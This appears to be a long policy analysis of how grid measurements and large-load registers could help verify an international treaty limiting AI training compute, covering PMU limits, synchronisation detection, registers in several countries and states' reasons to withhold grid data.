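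A looser test would also pick up other machines. Arc furnaces and rolling mills have load cycles, although their timing tends to be less regular. Other kinds of computing, including large scientific simulations, can have synchronised steps. The load of some data centres also oscillates for reasons unrelated to their computing, as an earlier case at Dominion showed.

*Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues, 2025) investigates a voltage oscillation near a cluster of data centres in the summer of 2022. It lasted about two hours one night, and staff at several substations noticed flicker. A natural mode at 10 to 11 Hz had gradually lost its damping, the tendency of an oscillation to die away, and had then jumped to a sustained oscillation at about 14.7 Hz. The cause was the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery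 units that keep servers running through a power cut, and not the computing workload. The data centre's owner confirmed that the units' input stage, which converts grid power for the batteries and servers, had produced the oscillation.

Whether an oscillation is in active or reactive power could help a verifier tell such cases apart. The 14.7 Hz oscillation was mainly in reactive power, which suggests it came from the control of electrical equipment. The 0.40 Hz swing was in active power, as expected from a changing computing load. Two cases at one company are far too few to establish a general rule.

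### What PMUs miss above a few cycles a second

The 14.7 Hz case also came close to the limit of what the PMU data could show. Dominion stored 30 reports a second, and a record like that can represent oscillations only up to half its reporting rate, or 15 Hz. A faster oscillation appears at a false, lower frequency, an effect engineers call aliasing:

f(apparent) = | f(true) − n · F |

where F is the reporting rate and n is the whole number that brings the result below F/2. A true frequency of 15.3 Hz would have given |15.3 − 30| = 14.7 Hz, exactly what the PMUs showed. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues could rule this out only because a fault recorder at one substation had happened to save six minutes of the raw waveform.

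In October 2024, the power draw of a large cryptocurrency mine on the ERCOT grid began to oscillate. Chatterjee and colleagues report that PMU data, at 30 reports a second, showed an oscillation of about 7.5 Hz and 25 MW, while a waveform recorder at the same place showed about 23 Hz and 50 MW. The PMU data therefore understated the frequency by a factor of about three and the size by a factor of about two.

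A phasor measurement unit (PMU) can report the wrong size for a fast oscillation in the load because it filters its data. To estimate a clean phasor at 50 or 60 Hz, it suppresses everything far from that frequency, including these oscillations. The international standard for PMUs defines two classes, P for fast response and M for stronger filtering of unwanted frequencies. A P-class unit has to follow oscillations accurately only up to 2 Hz and an M-class unit up to 5 Hz, and reporting more often does not raise these guaranteed limits. Some units do better, but few manufacturers publish how their filters behave.

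Chatterjee and colleagues fed artificial oscillations into a commercial PMU to measure the loss:

| Oscillation | At 60 reports a second | At 30 reports a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | Size preserved | Size preserved |
| 8 Hz | 9% lost in both classes | Very little lost in P class, more in M class |
| 15 Hz | Noticeable loss, larger in M class | Not visible |
| 27 Hz | 72% lost in P class, nearly all in M class | Not visible |

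These limits matter less for a verifier than for grid engineers. The basic cycle of a training step lies below 1 Hz, as did all of Dominion's rhythms, and PMUs are accurate in that range. The faster fluctuations within each computing phase would mostly disappear from PMU data. If those fluctuations carry extra information about the type of work, a verifier would need the waveform itself, which is expensive to collect. A Dominion pilot project that streamed waveforms from 66 substations produced about 3.9 terabytes a day. Collecting raw waveforms might make sense for a few suspect sites over a few weeks.

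### Searching for several sites at once

If a state split a training run among several sites, as Scher and Thiergart suggest it could, the sites' power use might rise and fall together, and a verifier could search for that pattern. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) developed a method to warn grid operators about loads that behave this way. It uses one reading per second, so it wouldn't need PMUs.

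The calculation takes the power at each of N substations, subtracts the average of the last 30 seconds to remove slow trends, and divides by the site's usual variation so that large and small sites count equally. For each 30-second window, it then computes the correlation between every pair of sites, which gives an N × N matrix. The synchronisation index (SI) is the matrix's largest eigenvalue divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues, which is the share of the total variation that a single common pattern can explain.

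If every pair of sites has the same correlation r, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (N − 1)r and each of the other N − 1 eigenvalues is 1 − r. They add up to N, so

SI = (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

For three sites, the index rises from 1/3 when they are unrelated (r = 0) to 1 when they are in perfect step (r = 1). An alarm sounds when the index stays far enough above its normal level for long enough.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method in an 800-second simulation of a standard 39-node model of the New England grid, with three artificial data centres of 200 to 250 MW each. The index separated labelled episodes of synchronised load from normal operation with an AUC of 0.851, meaning that a randomly chosen episode window had a higher index than a randomly chosen normal window 85.1 per cent of the time. The alarm worked less well, catching 52.0 per cent of the episode windows and 5 of the 13 separate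 episodes, and sounding in 20.8 per cent of the normal windows.

The method raised about 53 correct alarms and 139 false ones, because there were 668 normal windows and 102 episode windows. Only 28 per cent of its alarms were right, even though it was tested on three sites already known to be data centres.

Even these figures are probably too favourable. Chaudhary and colleagues labelled a window as an episode when the highest correlation between any two sites exceeded 0.60, using the same correlation matrix that produces the index. With three sites, the matrix contains just three correlations. The label depends on the largest and the index roughly follows their average, so a good AUC mainly shows that the two agree and doesn't establish that the method can find a real training run.

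The alarm's running total also seems to have carried over from one period to the next. The total rises each second by the amount the index exceeds 0.566, and the alarm triggers when it reaches 1.0. In one episode counted as caught, the index never went above 0.580, which adds at most 0.014 a second. Even the longest episode, at 38 seconds, would add only about 0.5 at that rate, so the total must already have been high when the caught episode began.

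The artificial loads are also open to doubt because researchers disagree about how communication between chips affects power. Chaudhary and colleagues model it as a brief spike, while Chatterjee and colleagues and the Dominion researchers describe it as the phase when power falls. Turning every site's pattern upside down leaves the correlations unchanged, but a short spike and a long dip have different shapes, so results for one may not hold for the other.

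SCADA readings are also subject to aliasing. At one reading per second, the method can represent cycles only up to 0.5 Hz, so Dominion's 0.7 Hz rhythm would appear at 0.3 Hz. Many control rooms record less often. At one reading every four seconds, both the 0.7 Hz and the 0.2 Hz rhythms would appear at 0.05 Hz, making them indistinguishable.

A verifier would also face a much larger search than the test did. Among 3,000 large customers there are about 4.5 million possible pairs. Even a method that wrongly linked one pair in a thousand would produce around 4,500 false pairs. Factories with the same shift times would add more, as would cooling systems that respond to the same weather. The approach could be more useful for checking a short list, such as sites that share an owner or a fast data link.

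### What mass disconnections reveal

Grid faults give a verifier another kind of evidence. Data centres protect their servers from disturbances by switching to batteries and then to generators, so when a fault makes the voltage dip, many can disconnect from the grid within moments of one another.

The largest case so far occurred in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026. PJM, the transmission operator for all or part of 13 US states, described it in *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* (2026). At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service. The grid's protection cleared the fault correctly, but data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. Losing so much load raised the voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, to leave the grid as well.

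The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but Dominion put the total at about 3,800 MW. Dominion's figure matches the 3,779 MW fall in PJM's total load, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. PJM does not explain why this fall is 290 MW smaller than the sum of the waves. Most likely, the waves count all the load that dropped off the grid and the lower figure is the net change, since some sites may have returned quickly and other customers' demand may have risen in the meantime. A verifier should expect gaps of this size, about 7 per cent, between measurements of the same event, even when they are reported honestly.

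A fault is therefore an unplanned test of every large load nearby. PMU records would show which substations lost load, in what order and how fast, whereas a half-hourly meter would show only that several sites used less power over that half hour. If a supposed cold store disconnected from the grid in the same fraction of a second as the known data centres, it would deserve a closer look. The loss of demand also raised the grid's frequency to 60.092 Hz, which distant sensors outside the operator's control could detect.

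A sudden loss of load is easy to misread, because sensitive electronics disconnect whatever their purpose. Cheerla reports that ERCOT has analysed 32 events since January 2023 in which at least 100 MW of load was lost. Of these, 28 involved cryptocurrency mines and none involved a conventional data centre. The largest loss from equipment other than computers, 818 MW, came from electronic motor drives.

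A site that stays connected through a voltage dip could still be a data centre. One data centre in Virginia shed about 20 per cent of its load when the voltage fell to 72 per cent of normal in May 2025, but shed all of it a month later when the voltage fell only to 75 per cent for slightly longer. Some sites disconnect after the third dip, and owners change these settings. US regulators are also preparing rules that would require large computing loads to stay connected through ordinary faults, and PJM expects the rules in 2027. If they work, there will be less of this evidence.

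### A workload cut and a switch to backup

If a site's draw from the grid suddenly falls from 100 MW to 80 MW, the operator may have paused part of its work or switched 20 MW of computing to batteries and generators. The difference matters to a verifier because computing on backup power continues without appearing in the grid's records.

*Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that voltage and current at the point of interconnection can be the same whether a data centre disconnects some of its equipment or its computers demand less power. In the paper's simplest model, the site's current is proportional to the connected share of its equipment multiplied by the power that the computers demand. A site with 80 per cent of its equipment connected and full demand therefore draws exactly the same current as a fully connected site with 80 per cent of full demand.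 The voltage is also the same, so no analysis of those two quantities can distinguish the cases once conditions have settled.

The moments just after a fault can be more informative. Disconnecting equipment removes its current abruptly, while a change in workload passes through the power supplies and their controls before it reaches the grid. Cheerla cites an estimate that the power supplies stretch any such change to about 50 milliseconds. An instrument's ability to detect the difference depends on the size of the drop, the noise in the measurements and how fast the instrument responds. PMUs are poorly suited to this because the standard M-class filter for 30 reports a second uses a window of about 19 cycles at 60 Hz, or roughly 320 milliseconds, which blurs a difference that lasts a small fraction of that time. A P-class filter uses about two cycles and would do better, but recordings of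 the raw waveform would be safer.

Reactive power can help distinguish a disconnection from a cut in workload. When every converter in the simulated facilities disconnected, more than 99 per cent of the remaining current was reactive, apparently because filters at the input stayed energised. After a cut in workload, the reactive share was 28 to 45 per cent. But partial disconnections gave 14 per cent in one test and 40 per cent in another, and the second figure falls within the range for workload cuts. Reactive power would therefore identify a site that had left the grid completely, but would not show whether the site that fell from 100 to 80 MW had partly disconnected or cut its workload.

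Albustami and colleagues propose adding data on the computers' workload, collected in a way that doesn't depend on whether the equipment is connected to the grid. This works for an electricity company investigating a cooperative customer, but a verifier would have to get the data from the party it suspects, and would have no such data to request for an undeclared site.

### Chips, models and purpose

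A PMU measures voltage and current at one point on the grid, and these do not determine several facts that matter to an AI agreement, including the number of chips. Suppose a site's power swings by 12 MW with each training step. If the chips are H100s in servers that draw 1.3 kW per chip, and their power falls by 40 per cent when they communicate, the swing comes from about 23,000 chips. If their power falls by only 15 per cent, it comes from more than 60,000. With newer chips at 1.8 kW each and a 40 per cent fall, it comes from about 17,000.

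The model is equally out of reach. The time for one training step is roughly

T = W / (n · s) + c

where W is the amount of arithmetic in the step, n is the number of chips, s is the speed each chip achieves and c is the time spent on communication. A PMU can measure T very accurately, but that leaves one equation with four unknowns. A developer who doubled both the number of chips and the data in each step would keep almost the same rhythm while doing twice the computing.

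PMU data can support a narrower claim, that many machines at a site are working in step. This would make large-scale training a more likely explanation than web hosting or ordinary inference, where users' requests arrive at different times. It would not show whether the agreement permits the run. A run at the draft treaty's limit takes about 360 MWh on H100s, and a 100 MW site uses that much in less than four hours. Dominion's data centre kept each of its rhythms for days, so if they came from training, the site had enough electricity for a forbidden run many times over. But it could equally have spent that time on a series of small, legal runs.

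## What registers of large loads contain

A large-load register is an official list of big electricity users with their location, size and connection details. It also identifies each site's owner and business, which meter and PMU records of the site's power use don't include. The customer or its electricity company supplies the entries, so they are declarations rather than measurements. A verifier would use them as a baseline to compare with meter readings, PMU data and satellite images.

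A verifier would first match the register's entries to metered customers. Suppose a region's register lists 40 sites above 50 MW, the meters show 43 customers whose demand has passed 50 MW, and 36 sites appear in both. The four sites that appear only in the register may not have been built yet, or may generate their own power. The verifier would first investigate the seven large customers missing from the register. The 36 matches would still need checking, since the registered size or type of business may not fit the meter readings.

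Governments and grid companies built the existing registers for planning, reliability or energy saving. Nobody designed one to check a treaty.

### Registers in the United States

PJM's Large Load Registry opened on 12 October 2026. Utilities must report customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site, such as a data centre or factory, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'* gives the threshold as 50 MW. The registry's main fields are the site's location, its capacity supply (the generation arranged to meet its demand) and its ramp schedule (how fast its load will grow).

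PJM had also wanted to be able to cut off large new customers first in an emergency if they brought no generation of their own. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the US transmission grid, rejected that proposal as an intrusion on the states' authority over retail rates, but it approved the register. PJM (2026) had told FERC that its stakeholders overwhelmingly supported a register.

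PJM's proposed data center register covered only new customers, according to E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. Such a register would miss sites already running when it opened, which are the ones a verifier most needs to find at the start of an agreement. A later PJM filing may close this gap. PJM now wants the register to set a baseline for each large site's current service so that it can study any increase, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

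By contrast, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grids of the United States and Canada, wants to register only the companies behind computing sites. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its strongest kind, on how the industry should model, study, monitor and operate computing loads. NERC (2026) noted that the owners of these loads were not registered under its existing criteria. In July, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file reliability standards and registration criteria by 31 December.

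The criteria changed during drafting. The April version covered sites of at least 20 MW, connected at 60 kilovolts (kV), with more than 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). In August, NERC raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV and split the registration into one for the owner and one for the operator, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). The split would help a verifier, because the company that owns a data centre often doesn't run the computers inside it.

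Three draft standards that NERC (2026) published in August could require registered companies to provide modelling data for connection studies, operational data, and disturbance monitoring. The monitoring could put fast recorders at these sites. NERC's board adopted the first standards on 26 October (Cheerla), and NERC sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). They are not yet enforceable. FERC also wants a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027 (Meier, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG*).

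A register of all large loads is more useful for verification than a register of data centres. A computing site described as a factory would not appear in NERC's register, which covers only computing. It would appear in PJM's, which covers all large loads, and the verifier could check its label against other records.

Texas has its own rules, because FERC has little authority over ERCOT's grid. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new connections of 75 MW or more. Applicants must disclose whether they have a similar request pending elsewhere in the state and what backup generators they will have on site. Texas separately requires cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW to register their location, owner and expected demand with the state's Public Utility Commission. ERCOT publishes totals for large loads but doesn't name the customers.

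The United States has no single register of large loads that a verifier could request. Six regional grid operators filed separate large-load rules in late 2026, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes common tools but no national tariff. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal statistics agency, collects electricity sales by broad class of customer, so most data centres are counted within the commercial total. In early 2024 it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their consumption, then dropped the survey after the industry sued. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants Congress to have FERC or EIA compel data centres to report their energy use. It also wants FERC to maintain a national database of proposed sites.

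### Registers in Europe, Australia and China

The European Union has the most detailed register of data centres. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364 requires annual reports from operators whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kW. Operators report the site's owner, operator, location and start date, its installed power and floor area, its energy and water consumption, and the capacity of its servers and storage.

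With these fields, a verifier could run checks that the American registers don't allow. It could compare annual energy use directly with meter readings, and divide installed power by computer-room floor area to help identify AI halls by their high power density.

But the European Commission publishes only national and EU-wide totals and must keep each site's figures confidential. The directive behind the regulation also exempts data centres used for defence and civil protection. A government that wanted to hide a training site could place it under its defence ministry without breaking any reporting rule. This gap is worse for a treaty than a high reporting threshold, because a site of any size can be exempt depending on who controls it.

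Australia's rule for large loads took effect on 12 November 2026. It applies to inverter-based loads above 30 MW, such as data centres, which connect through power electronics. Cheerla describes it as a set of requirements for staying connected during faults, and says the market operator has yet to issue modelling guidelines. The rule creates technical files on individual sites but no public list.

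China's Energy Conservation Law requires organisations that use energy equivalent to 10,000 tonnes of coal or more a year to report their consumption annually to the energy-saving authorities. For a site that runs on electricity alone, the threshold is equivalent to a steady load of about 9 MW if officials count only the heat value of the electricity, or about 4 MW if they count the coal a power station burns to make it. This is low enough to cover large data centres, but the threshold applies to whole organisations rather than individual buildings. China doesn't routinely publish the figures for each site.

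The thresholds correspond to the following numbers of H100 chips, using the earlier assumption of 1.53 kW per chip with cooling. The European figure leaves out cooling because the rule counts only computing equipment.

| Record | Threshold | H100s at the threshold | Holder | What outsiders can see | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM Large Load Registry | 50 MW | 33,000 | PJM | No general publication of entries | Smaller sites, possibly older ones |
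| NERC registration (not yet in force) | 50 MW at 100 kV or more | 33,000 | NERC | Names of registered companies | Factories, and sites on lower-voltage lines |
| Texas, Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | 49,000 | Utilities and ERCOT | Totals | Connections made before the law |
| EU database | 500 kW of computing equipment | 390 | European Commission | Totals by country | Defence and civil protection |
| Australian connection rule | 30 MW | 20,000 | Grid companies and the market operator | No public list | Loads without power electronics |
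| Chinese energy reports | About 4 to 9 MW | 2,500 to 6,000 | Energy-saving authorities | Few site figures | Smaller users |

The draft treaty starts at 16 H100-equivalents, so even the EU threshold is about 24 times too high to cover every cluster the treaty would regulate, and PJM's is about 2,000 times too high. The thresholds would also miss many ordinary data centres. Harvard researchers estimated that 403 of the largest US data centres used 82 million MWh in a year, according to Times Leader's *Climate talks unveil clean AI pledge*. That is an average of 23 MW each, which would have met NERC's April threshold of 20 MW. A site of that size would meet the 50 MW threshold that replaced it only if its peak load were more than twice its average.

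### How little checking stands behind an entry

Many of the technical details in a grid company's files are also declared by the customer. Operators ask large customers for a computer model that predicts how the site will respond to a fault. None of the procedures Cheerla examined includes a check of this model against the site's measured response, although operators require such checks of generators. Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, uses data centres' own model data to calculate how much data-centre demand the national grid can accept, and has said it will not do electrical testing at grid level. Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, comes closest to such a check. It monitors new sites for a period before declaring them ready, but sets no minimum accuracy for their models.

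Cheerla found two published comparisons between standard models and real events at data centres, and in both the model failed to match the event. In one, the simulated current differed from the recorded current by 22 per cent for a shallow voltage dip and 112 per cent for a deep one. A verifier therefore couldn't treat a mismatch between a site's file and its measured behaviour as a sign of cheating, because files submitted honestly also produce large mismatches.

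Some places also do not check whether data centres keep to their promised size. Phoenix, Arizona, requires a data centre to have a letter from the utility agreeing to serve it, but the AI Now Institute points out that the city cannot enforce the limits once the site is running.

### How honest registers mislead

Developers often ask several utilities for power before they choose a site. A company that wants one 100 MW data centre and applies in three places adds 300 MW to the connection queues. Others apply for projects they may never build, to hold a place in the queue. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, a report from ITIF, a think tank that generally favours the technology industry, warns that both practices make queue data overstate real needs. In Texas, requests from large loads had passed 200,000 MW by late 2025, more than twice the highest demand ERCOT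 has ever served.

A verifier that counted every queue entry as a site would waste inspections on places where nothing has been built. It would do better to use the queue as a list of places to watch and to count a site as real once its meter registers load. Senate Bill 6 helps identify duplicate requests because it requires developers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. It does not cover requests in other states, so a developer also considering a site in Ohio would not have to disclose that.

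If a building is leased, its entry may name the landlord, who signed the connection agreement, rather than the tenant, who owns the chips and can leave after a few years. Cheerla cites a developer who told an industry workshop that it is unclear whether the company that builds the data centre or its tenant should validate the site's model. A register could therefore describe the building correctly but contain no useful information about the party bound by an AI agreement.

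The owner's name can also mislead. Developers commonly set up a separate company for each project, for ordinary tax and liability reasons, and negotiate under non-disclosure agreements, which the AI Now Institute wants regulators to ban from utility proceedings. Ten entries with ten unfamiliar names may therefore belong to one firm, and the verifier would need company records as well as the register to find out.

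Sites can fall below a threshold because of how a register counts them. Dominion's 100 MW data centre, for example, normally splits its load equally between two connections. A register that counted connections would list it as two 50 MW entries, and a small change in the split would push one of them under PJM's threshold. In June, FERC (2026) suggested a definition that avoids this by counting the peak load at a single site behind one or more points of interconnection.

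That definition doesn't help with separate sites. Two 45 MW data centres a few kilometres apart would together hold about 59,000 H100s, but neither would have to be listed in a register with a 50 MW threshold. Either one could complete the draft treaty's forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten hours. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) describes clauses that add up demand across a company's affiliates, which some utilities use for financial reasons. These clauses would catch separate sites only if the utility knew who the affiliates were, and shell companies make that harder to find out.

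Entries also go out of date. Taiwan Semiconductor's chip factory in Phoenix will grow from 200 MW in its first phase to about 1,000 MW, according to *Large Load Tariffs and Projects*, a public list of named customers from the Edison Electric Institute, the trade body for US investor-owned utilities. A verifier that compared later meter readings with the first-phase entry would find about five times the listed load at a legal factory. The ramp schedule in PJM's register would prevent that mistake if someone keeps it up to date.

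### A data centre listed as a metals plant

Suppose a register lists a 100 MW site as an aluminium smelter, but the building holds about 65,000 H100s used mostly for training. The records that might contradict the label become available at different times.

The main fields in PJM's connection application would not expose a data centre registered as a smelter, because a smelter also has a location, a power supply and a load that grows in stages. The Texas question about backup generators could, because data centres normally install enough diesel generation to carry their full load and smelters rarely do. An answer of 100 MW would conflict with the claim to be a smelter before the site had drawn any power. An owner who lied about the business would probably lie about the generators too, but an image from above would show rows of generators and none of the silos that hold a smelter's raw material.

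Interval meter readings would support the false label if the register described a training site as a smelter, because both can draw steady power day and night. A steel recycler with an electric arc furnace would be easier to rule out, because the furnace melts scrap in batches. Suppose it draws 100 MW for 45 minutes, then 10 MW for 15 minutes while workers empty and refill it. A half-hour reading would be 100 MW with no break and 55 MW with a whole break. A day of readings near 95 MW would therefore contradict the register entry.

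For the smelter, the first grid measurements to contradict the register would probably come from a PMU. Smelter operators keep the current as steady as they can so that the chemistry stays stable. If a PMU at the site's substation recorded the rhythm of AI training for days, the owner would find it hard to explain.

A grid fault might later provide more evidence of whether a load is a data centre or a smelter. According to Cheerla, data centres that switch to backup generators usually can't reconnect to the grid for 20 to 30 minutes because the generators have a minimum running time. A smelter with no backup would need its power back as soon as possible, since the metal in its cells starts to freeze within hours.

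An inspector could also check a site's physical product, which doesn't require grid data. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 MWh, so a 100 MW smelter would make roughly 170 tonnes a day and need about twice that weight of raw material. The inspector could look for the around 20 lorry loads going in and out each day, or for sales of the aluminium.

The wording of a register entry determines how soon meter readings can show that it is false. "Metals" covers both smelters and arc furnaces, so a verifier who knew only that category could not use meter readings to dispute a site's claim to be either one. A register built for verification would need to name the product and the expected load factor.

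### The Antalya pledge

Governments have agreed to very little international disclosure of data-centre energy use. Reporting to the EU database is compulsory, but only in the EU and the few neighbouring countries that adopt its energy law. The broadest attempt is the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge, which Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, launched on 16 November 2026 at the COP31 climate talks.

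The pledge is voluntary and open to governments, companies and research institutions. It calls for data centres to run on clean power and use energy and water efficiently, and for their environmental effects to be assessed and the results shared. Only the commitment to share these results is relevant to verification, and the published descriptions don't mention a size threshold, a list of sites or access to meter readings.

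By the end of the talks, 11 governments had signed the pledge: Algeria, Andorra, Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Luxembourg, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Korea, Turkey and Uganda. The United States and China had not, according to Discover (2026), and Alibaba was the only large technology company to join. Germany and Luxembourg already report under the EU rules, so the pledge adds little for them. Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, welcomed the pledge's direction but said it lacked accountability mechanisms.

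The Harvard study of 403 data centres came out on the same day, and its methods show how little the largest host of AI computing discloses. The researchers had to estimate the sites' electricity use by combining available data with modelling, which outside experts thought reasonable because companies don't publish the figures. Their estimate of carbon emissions was two to three times higher than those in earlier studies, though some of that difference may come from the choice of sites and years. Industry-wide estimates that differ this much can't show whether one building uses more power than its owner declared.

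## Why states might refuse to hand over grid data

Scher and colleagues call electricity data "generally less sensitive than other intelligence sources" and therefore easier to share with a verifier. But a state may still withhold data that is less sensitive than intelligence, because intelligence is especially hard to share. Releasing a satellite image or an intercepted message, unlike a meter reading, shows rivals how an agency collects information. No nuclear arms control treaty requires intelligence agencies to share what they know, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), and the sharing that does happen is voluntary, informal and inconsistent.

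A state that hands over its own grid records has different worries, because the records describe its territory and the verifier's staff may include citizens of its rivals. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. One of the first steps they suggest is a pledge by the United States and China not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids. They evidently see grids as likely targets, which makes it harder to treat the records as harmless.

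### Helping an attacker choose targets

American law already restricts access to some grid information. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's rules on critical energy infrastructure information protect specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that would be useful in planning an attack, but not information that gives only a facility's general location. The protected material is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and outsiders requesting it must explain why they need it and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

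By this definition, a verifier could request much of what it needs without asking for protected information. A site's address is only a location, and its half-hourly consumption is not an engineering design. But the energy balance used to find sites that bypass their meters requires a list of the meters each substation supplies and an estimate of the losses in between. Together these are among the most sensitive records, because they come close to a model of the network, which FERC does protect.

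A network model helps an attacker because it shows which equipment the grid most depends on. In 2014, the Wall Street Journal described an internal study by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which found that losing nine particular substations out of about 55,000 on a hot summer day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout. Anyone can find a substation on a map, but identifying those nine requires knowing where power would flow once they failed.

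Hackers have looked for this kind of information. In 2025, the industrial security company Dragos reported that intruders had spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small Massachusetts utility, looking for data on the layout of its grid. Dragos linked them to Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies say works for the Chinese government. China denies this.

PMU data carries some of the same information. The power flowing along a line between two substations is approximately

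P = V₁ · V₂ · sin(δ₁ − δ₂) / X

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at each end, δ₁ and δ₂ are their angles, and X is the line's reactance, which limits how much alternating current it carries. A 345-kilovolt line with a reactance of 30 ohms and an angle difference of 10 degrees carries about 690 MW. Someone with PMU records from every substation could estimate which lines run close to their limits. But a verifier looking for training needs only the active power of one site. The operator can calculate that at the substation and leave the angles out.

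NERC's security standards regulate how data must travel more than who may receive it. CIP-011 requires companies to protect information that could help an intruder get into the computers that control the grid. CIP-012 requires them to protect real-time monitoring data from disclosure and tampering as it travels between control centres. Neither is aimed at old meter readings. A utility would worry far more about a verifier that wanted a live connection to a control room than about one that accepted a monthly file, because an intruder could use the connection to get in.

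In Europe, the decision rests largely with each government, so countries on the same grid could respond differently to a verifier's request. The EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities, which covers energy companies, limits exchanges of confidential information to what is relevant and proportionate. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state refuse to supply any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests.

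Sharing the data after a delay would partly address the security objection. An attacker couldn't use month-old readings to find out which line is overloaded tonight, and a verifier could still use them to detect a 10 MW site. However, substations stay in place, so an attacker could identify the important ones from old data almost as well as from new data.

The draft treaty would itself make sharing grid data riskier, because it lets members take "protective actions" to stop a state from developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Scher and colleagues describe these actions as a last resort, but the options include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on AI hardware. A list of large computing sites and the substations that feed them would help a member plan such a strike. Sharing less detailed data would hardly reduce this risk, because a site's address is enough to target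 it.

States have some reason to fear that data shared for verification could help an adversary attack them. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had visited for years. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to bring about the attack, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with it. The agency rejected the charge but still lost access because of the suspicion.

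However, grid records would add little to this risk for a state that complies with the agreement. It would already have declared its AI sites to the verifier, and most of the large ones are visible in satellite images.

### Military bases and weapons plants

Electricity use can reveal what a secret plant is making. In 1958, a power engineer who worked with the CIA noticed a photograph of a control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonyok*. The photograph showed a display of the regional grid, which helped analysts estimate how much power reached nuclear plants in the Urals. Henry Lowenhaupt, who took part, described the work in *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967).

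An analyst can estimate a plant's output from its electricity use. Gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers, used very roughly 480 MWh per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. From that figure, an analyst could estimate that a plant drawing a steady 100 MW, or 2,400 MWh a day, made about 5 kg a day. Similarly, a verifier that can tell when a claimed aluminium smelter is fake can also calculate how much metal a real one produces, some of it for aircraft. Half-hourly readings would also show when a large munitions plant added a night shift.

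A cutoff of 10 MW would keep many military sites out of the records. Modern centrifuges enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that older gaseous diffusion plants needed, so a plant making 5 kg of highly enriched uranium a day would now draw only about 2 MW. Shipyards and the largest bases would still appear.

A state could ask to exclude military sites, which would create the same loophole as the defence exemption in the EU's data-centre register. Scher and colleagues expect foreign intelligence services to struggle with projects inside military facilities, so the exemption would remove grid data where other evidence is weakest.

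Harack and colleagues face a similar problem with a proposed registry of AI chips, because precise locations would be especially sensitive for armed forces. They suggest giving less precise locations, or letting a state take public responsibility for a chip without saying where it is. The equivalent for electricity would be to report one total for all military sites in each region. If a region's bases together used 300 MW, a hidden 10 MW site would raise the total by about 3 per cent, and a cold winter could raise it by as much.

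Inspections are another way around the problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host state can cover up sensitive equipment before inspectors enter, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. This could work well for computing because, as Scher and colleagues point out, a large data centre is unmistakable from the inside. An inspector would only need to glance into each large building, without taking an inventory. But the draft treaty's 20 challenge inspections a year would cover only a small share of a major military power's bases, so the state's consent to routine visits would matter more than its electricity data.

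### Laws that keep data at home

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, sorts data by the harm its misuse could cause. "Core" data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important parts of people's livelihood or major public interests, and gets the strictest controls. Regulations in force since January 2025 define the class below, "important" data, as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked or altered. A company must pass a government security assessment before sending important data abroad.

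The reference to precision and scale suggests that classification would depend on how detailed the data is and how much it covers. One factory's annual consumption probably wouldn't count as important data. Half-hourly readings from every customer above 10 MW might, and a detailed model of the national grid almost certainly would, perhaps even as core data. A Chinese grid company that sent such data to a verifier on its own initiative would risk heavy fines or criminal charges.

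The Chinese government would face no such obstacle if it wanted to share. The law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, but the same article requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A verifier is neither a court nor a police force, but the article shows that Chinese law already provides for sharing data under treaties. Similarly, the US Justice Department has since April 2025 restricted transfers of bulk personal data, and of some government-related data, to China, Russia and four other countries, but it exempts transfers that international agreements authorise.

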